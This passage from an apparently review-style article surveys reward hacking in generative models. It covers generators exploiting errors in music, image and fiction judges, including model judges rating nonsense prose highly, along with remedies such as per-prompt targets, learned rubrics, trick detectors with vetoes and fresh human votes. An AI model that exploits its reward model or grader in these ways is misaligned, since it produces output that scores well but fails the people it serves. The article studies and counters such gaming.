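Kim and colleagues found that optimising for the same judge, TuneJury, can improve one generator's output and make another's worse. They left the generators unchanged and adjusted only the random noise from which each clip starts. In each of five rounds, they generated a clip, scored it with TuneJury, and changed the noise in the direction that would raise the score.

| Generator | TuneJury score | Distance from real music | Match with the description |
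|---|---|---|---|
| TangoFlux, before | −0.98 | 4.26 | 0.150 |
| TangoFlux, after | 0.58 | 2.05 | 0.193 |
| Stable Audio Open Small, before | 0.16 | 1.07 | 0.196 |
| Stable Audio Open Small, after | 0.40 | 1.57 | 0.189 |

TangoFlux's clips scored higher on all 100 prompts. They also moved closer to a collection of real recordings and matched their descriptions better. Stable Audio Open Small improved its TuneJury score on only 19 of 30 prompts, and its clips moved further from real music. They also matched their descriptions slightly less well, but with so few prompts that difference could easily be noise.

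TangoFlux started with much lower scores. The likely explanation is that a poor clip has obvious faults that the judge can detect, so raising its score means fixing them. Once those faults are gone, a higher score is more likely to come from the judge's errors. This fits the rise and fall of the over-optimisation curves, although two generators are too few to confirm it.

Kim and colleagues also trained a generator, FluxAudio-S, on its own output. It made 900 clips, and they trained it on the 90 that TuneJury scored highest. With larger training steps, the average TuneJury score rose by up to 0.42, but the clips also moved further from real music. In a separate test, they repeated the whole cycle with small steps, and by the third round the TuneJury score had fallen below its starting level.

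These measures are all automatic, so we can't tell from them whether listeners would agree. Moving away from a reference collection also isn't necessarily bad for creative work, since a generator that invented a good new genre would do the same.

### High literary marks for near-nonsense

In Heilig's experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5 models rated far-fetched nonsense above plain sentences about a man in the rain, which shows that a simple recipe can fool a judge of fiction. Three flat sentences about the rain aren't much of a story, though, and a judge could reasonably give them a low mark. Training would strongly push a generator towards nonsense only if the nonsense also outscored the best sensible prose the generator could produce. A test with good short stories, and versions of them that gradually lose their meaning, would measure this more directly.

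Heilig also infers that GPT-5's own prose is strange because OpenAI trained it with model judges that reward such writing. This is plausible, since the image experiments show that generators exploit their judges' errors. But Heilig made the nonsense passages himself, so his experiments don't show where GPT-5's style came from. GPT-5 might have learned it from human raters who were impressed by elaborate language, as Ismayilzada and colleagues' lay readers seemed to be.

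A developer could test the inference by training two copies of one model to write stories. People would choose the better story when training the first copy, and a model would choose when training the second. If only the second copy started to write about whispering photons, the model judge would be the likely cause. If both did, human taste would be a better explanation.

Shevlin replied that people may be fooled in similar ways. Researchers could test this by giving readers the same passages without saying where they came from. Literary experts and casual readers might well react differently, as they did to the five-sentence stories.

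But the reply doesn't help someone training a generator, because if people are fooled too, a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would still reward nonsense. A developer therefore has to worry both that the reward model may not match the people whose choices it learned from and that those choices may differ from what the people would value on reflection.

### Combining several judges

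Adding several judges' scores together doesn't work very well as a remedy, although a trick that exploits one judge may fail with another. When Hong and colleagues combined HPS with the object detector, training was more stable, but the pictures were still over-saturated and distorted. The two judges shared a blind spot, and a gain on one score could make up for a loss on the other.

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, tested this with four judges of pictures. They trained a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 on one judge at a time and on weighted sums of all four judges' scores. For each prompt, they checked whether every judge scored the new picture higher than the original generator's. After training on just one of the judges, HPS, the new pictures beat the originals 88% of the time by HPS's scores, but only 8% of the time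 by all four judges' scores at once. Training on the weighted sums raised that 8% to between 12% and 13%.

Training on a single judge, HP, gave 14%, about as good a result as training on a mixture of four. In an earlier test, HP correctly predicted people's choices 88% of the time, compared with 73% for HPS and 60% for CLIP. One of the two datasets in that test was the researchers' own, so HP's advantage may be smaller on other datasets.

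Ba and colleagues argue that weighted sums of scores fail partly because they set the same target for every prompt, although the highest score a good picture can reach varies between prompts. The loss function they criticise is a constant minus that sum, and the constant can't affect training because its derivative is zero. But training never stops pushing for a higher score, and that does matter. Once a picture of a plain grey wall is as good as it can be, the model can raise its score only by tricking the judge.

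Their remedy is to set a realistic target for each prompt. They generate 50 pictures and keep each one unless another scores at least as high with every judge and higher with at least one. Training then pulls the other pictures' scores towards those of the pictures they kept. GPT-4o inspects the results at intervals, and if it detects hacking, the researchers drop the judge responsible and return to an earlier version of the generator. In the final stage, the remaining judges' targets rise as the generator improves.

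This raised the share of pictures that all four judges preferred to the original generator's to 17%. Ten people compared pictures made from 300 prompts for appeal and fidelity to the prompt. They chose the new method's pictures over the original generator's 76% of the time, over those from a weighted sum 80%, and over those from HP alone 61%.

These are among the most direct human results for any remedy, but they are less precise than expected from 300 prompts. All the published win rates are exact fractions of 93, so each may come from only 93 comparisons. If so, the 95% interval for the comparison with HP alone would run from about 51% to 71%.

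### Explicit rubrics

A written rubric shows what a judge is rewarding, which a single score doesn't. Kao and colleagues developed a way to learn rubrics from only 256 human comparisons. A language model explains why people might have preferred one picture in each pair and turns its explanations into general rules. A second model then scores the pictures against each rule, and a regression finds the rules that best predict people's choices and gives each a weight. The system repeats this for ten rounds, writing new rules for the pairs it got wrong, and keeps the best 20 rules.

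On HPSv3's own kind of data, the resulting judge agreed with people 64% of the time, compared with 74% for HPSv3, but it was the better reward for training. Training on the rubrics raised the generator's score on the automatic test from 61.0 to 62.7, whereas training on HPSv3 had lowered it to 58.8.

Thirty graduate students also compared four pictures for each of 20 prompts: one from the original generator and one from each of three trained versions. They chose the version trained on learned rubrics 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The instructions encouraged them to check requested objects and spatial relations, which probably helped this version because it was trained with explicit rules about the prompt. The result could also differ on another set of prompts, since there were only 20.

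Learned rubrics can still contain biases that encourage reward hacking. One published set includes a rule that favours composition and atmosphere over literal accuracy, such as showing the right number of objects, if the more atmospheric picture looks much better. A generator optimised against that rule could score well with attractive pictures that don't match the prompt. However, a developer can read the rule and delete it, which is much harder with a preference hidden inside a reward model.

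### Penalties for known tricks

Once developers know how a model exploits a judge, they can build a detector for it. Hong and colleagues used a model to detect unrealistic distortions and used its probability of finding none as an extra reward. They tuned the detector's instructions on about 200 pictures. It scored the undistorted picture higher in 80% of their test pairs, well above the rate for any existing judge. Adding this reward to HPS raised the larger Janus-Pro's realism rating from 0.47 to 0.66, while its aesthetic rating fell from 0.65 to 0.58. Models gave all these ratings, so we don't know whether people would notice the improvement or prefer the less colourful pictures.

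Ban and colleagues examined 205 cases in which their trained generator had failed and found two recurring tricks: unrequested garbled text and the drift towards photographs. They built detectors for both. If a detector finds a trick, it cancels any positive reward from the preference model, but a picture gets no extra reward for avoiding the trick.

The absence of a bonus mattered. With this one-sided veto, the trained generator beat the original in 63% of comparisons judged by Gemini. When the researchers instead added the detectors' verdicts to the total as an ordinary reward, it won only 53%. A bonus for avoiding garbled text gives the generator another score to raise, perhaps by avoiding text altogether.

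However, the version with vetoes did no better overall than the version without them, which won 64%. The two versions failed on mostly different prompts, and averaging their weights produced a generator that won 66%. The vetoes may have stopped the tricks they targeted while making the generator worse in other ways. They also can't stop tricks that nobody has noticed.

### Which remedies people have checked

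Ban and colleagues also entered their generators on Arena's public leaderboard, which ranks them by users' blind comparisons. FLUX.2-dev rose from 1,133 points to 1,190 with the preference model and checklists, and to 1,202 with the averaged weights. On the usual Elo scale, these gains mean that users would prefer the trained versions' pictures to the original's about 58% and 60% of the time, respectively.

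| Remedy | Who checked the pictures | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Separate targets for each prompt (Ba and colleagues) | Ten people | Beat the original 76% of the time |
| Learned rubrics (Kao and colleagues) | Thirty people | Chosen 45% of the time from four pictures |
| Preference model with checklists (Ban and colleagues) | Arena users | About a 58% win rate against the original |
| The same, averaged with a version that had vetoes (Ban and colleagues) | Arena users | About a 60% win rate against the original |
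| Vetoes on their own (Ban and colleagues) | Two models | No better than without vetoes |
| Penalty for distortions (Hong and colleagues) | Models only | Higher realism, sometimes lower aesthetic ratings |

The leaderboard is good evidence that Arena's users prefer the trained FLUX.2-dev to the original. It doesn't show that the vetoes helped, because the 12-point difference between the two trained versions is within the margin of error. The users also belong to the same public whose votes trained the reward model, so a different audience might be less impressed. Most of the researchers work for the company that runs the leaderboard.

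### Fresh human votes

In the example of the thousand drafts, the trick appeared in only 0.2% of random pairs, so the judge had little chance to learn that people dislike it. After heavy training, the trick appears in most of the generator's output. A few hundred new votes on that output would then reveal that people dislike it, and the developer could retrain the judge before continuing. Ban and colleagues used the leaderboard votes on their trained generators as a final test and didn't use them to update the reward.

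New votes help stop a generator from exploiting a judge only if they change how the judge ranks that generator's outputs. Kim and colleagues use new votes to correct TuneJury's scores for generators released after its training, which takes about 25 times less data than retraining. But this correction raises or lowers all of a generator's scores together and leaves their order unchanged, so it wouldn't stop that generator from exploiting the judge.

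New votes also can't correct a mistake that the voters make. If voters like landscapes with a person nobody requested, or are impressed by writing in which photons whisper, more votes will train the judge to reward these things more reliably. The developer would need to find different voters, such as literary editors, or ask different questions, such as whether a reader could explain what a passage means.

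Even without retraining the judge, a developer can use human votes to decide when to stop training the generator. If people compared about 200 pairs of outputs from the trained generator and the original, the results would distinguish a true win rate of 60% from an even split roughly four times out of five. Repeating this at several points during training would take perhaps a thousand votes, and would reveal a large drop in quality while the judge's score was still rising.
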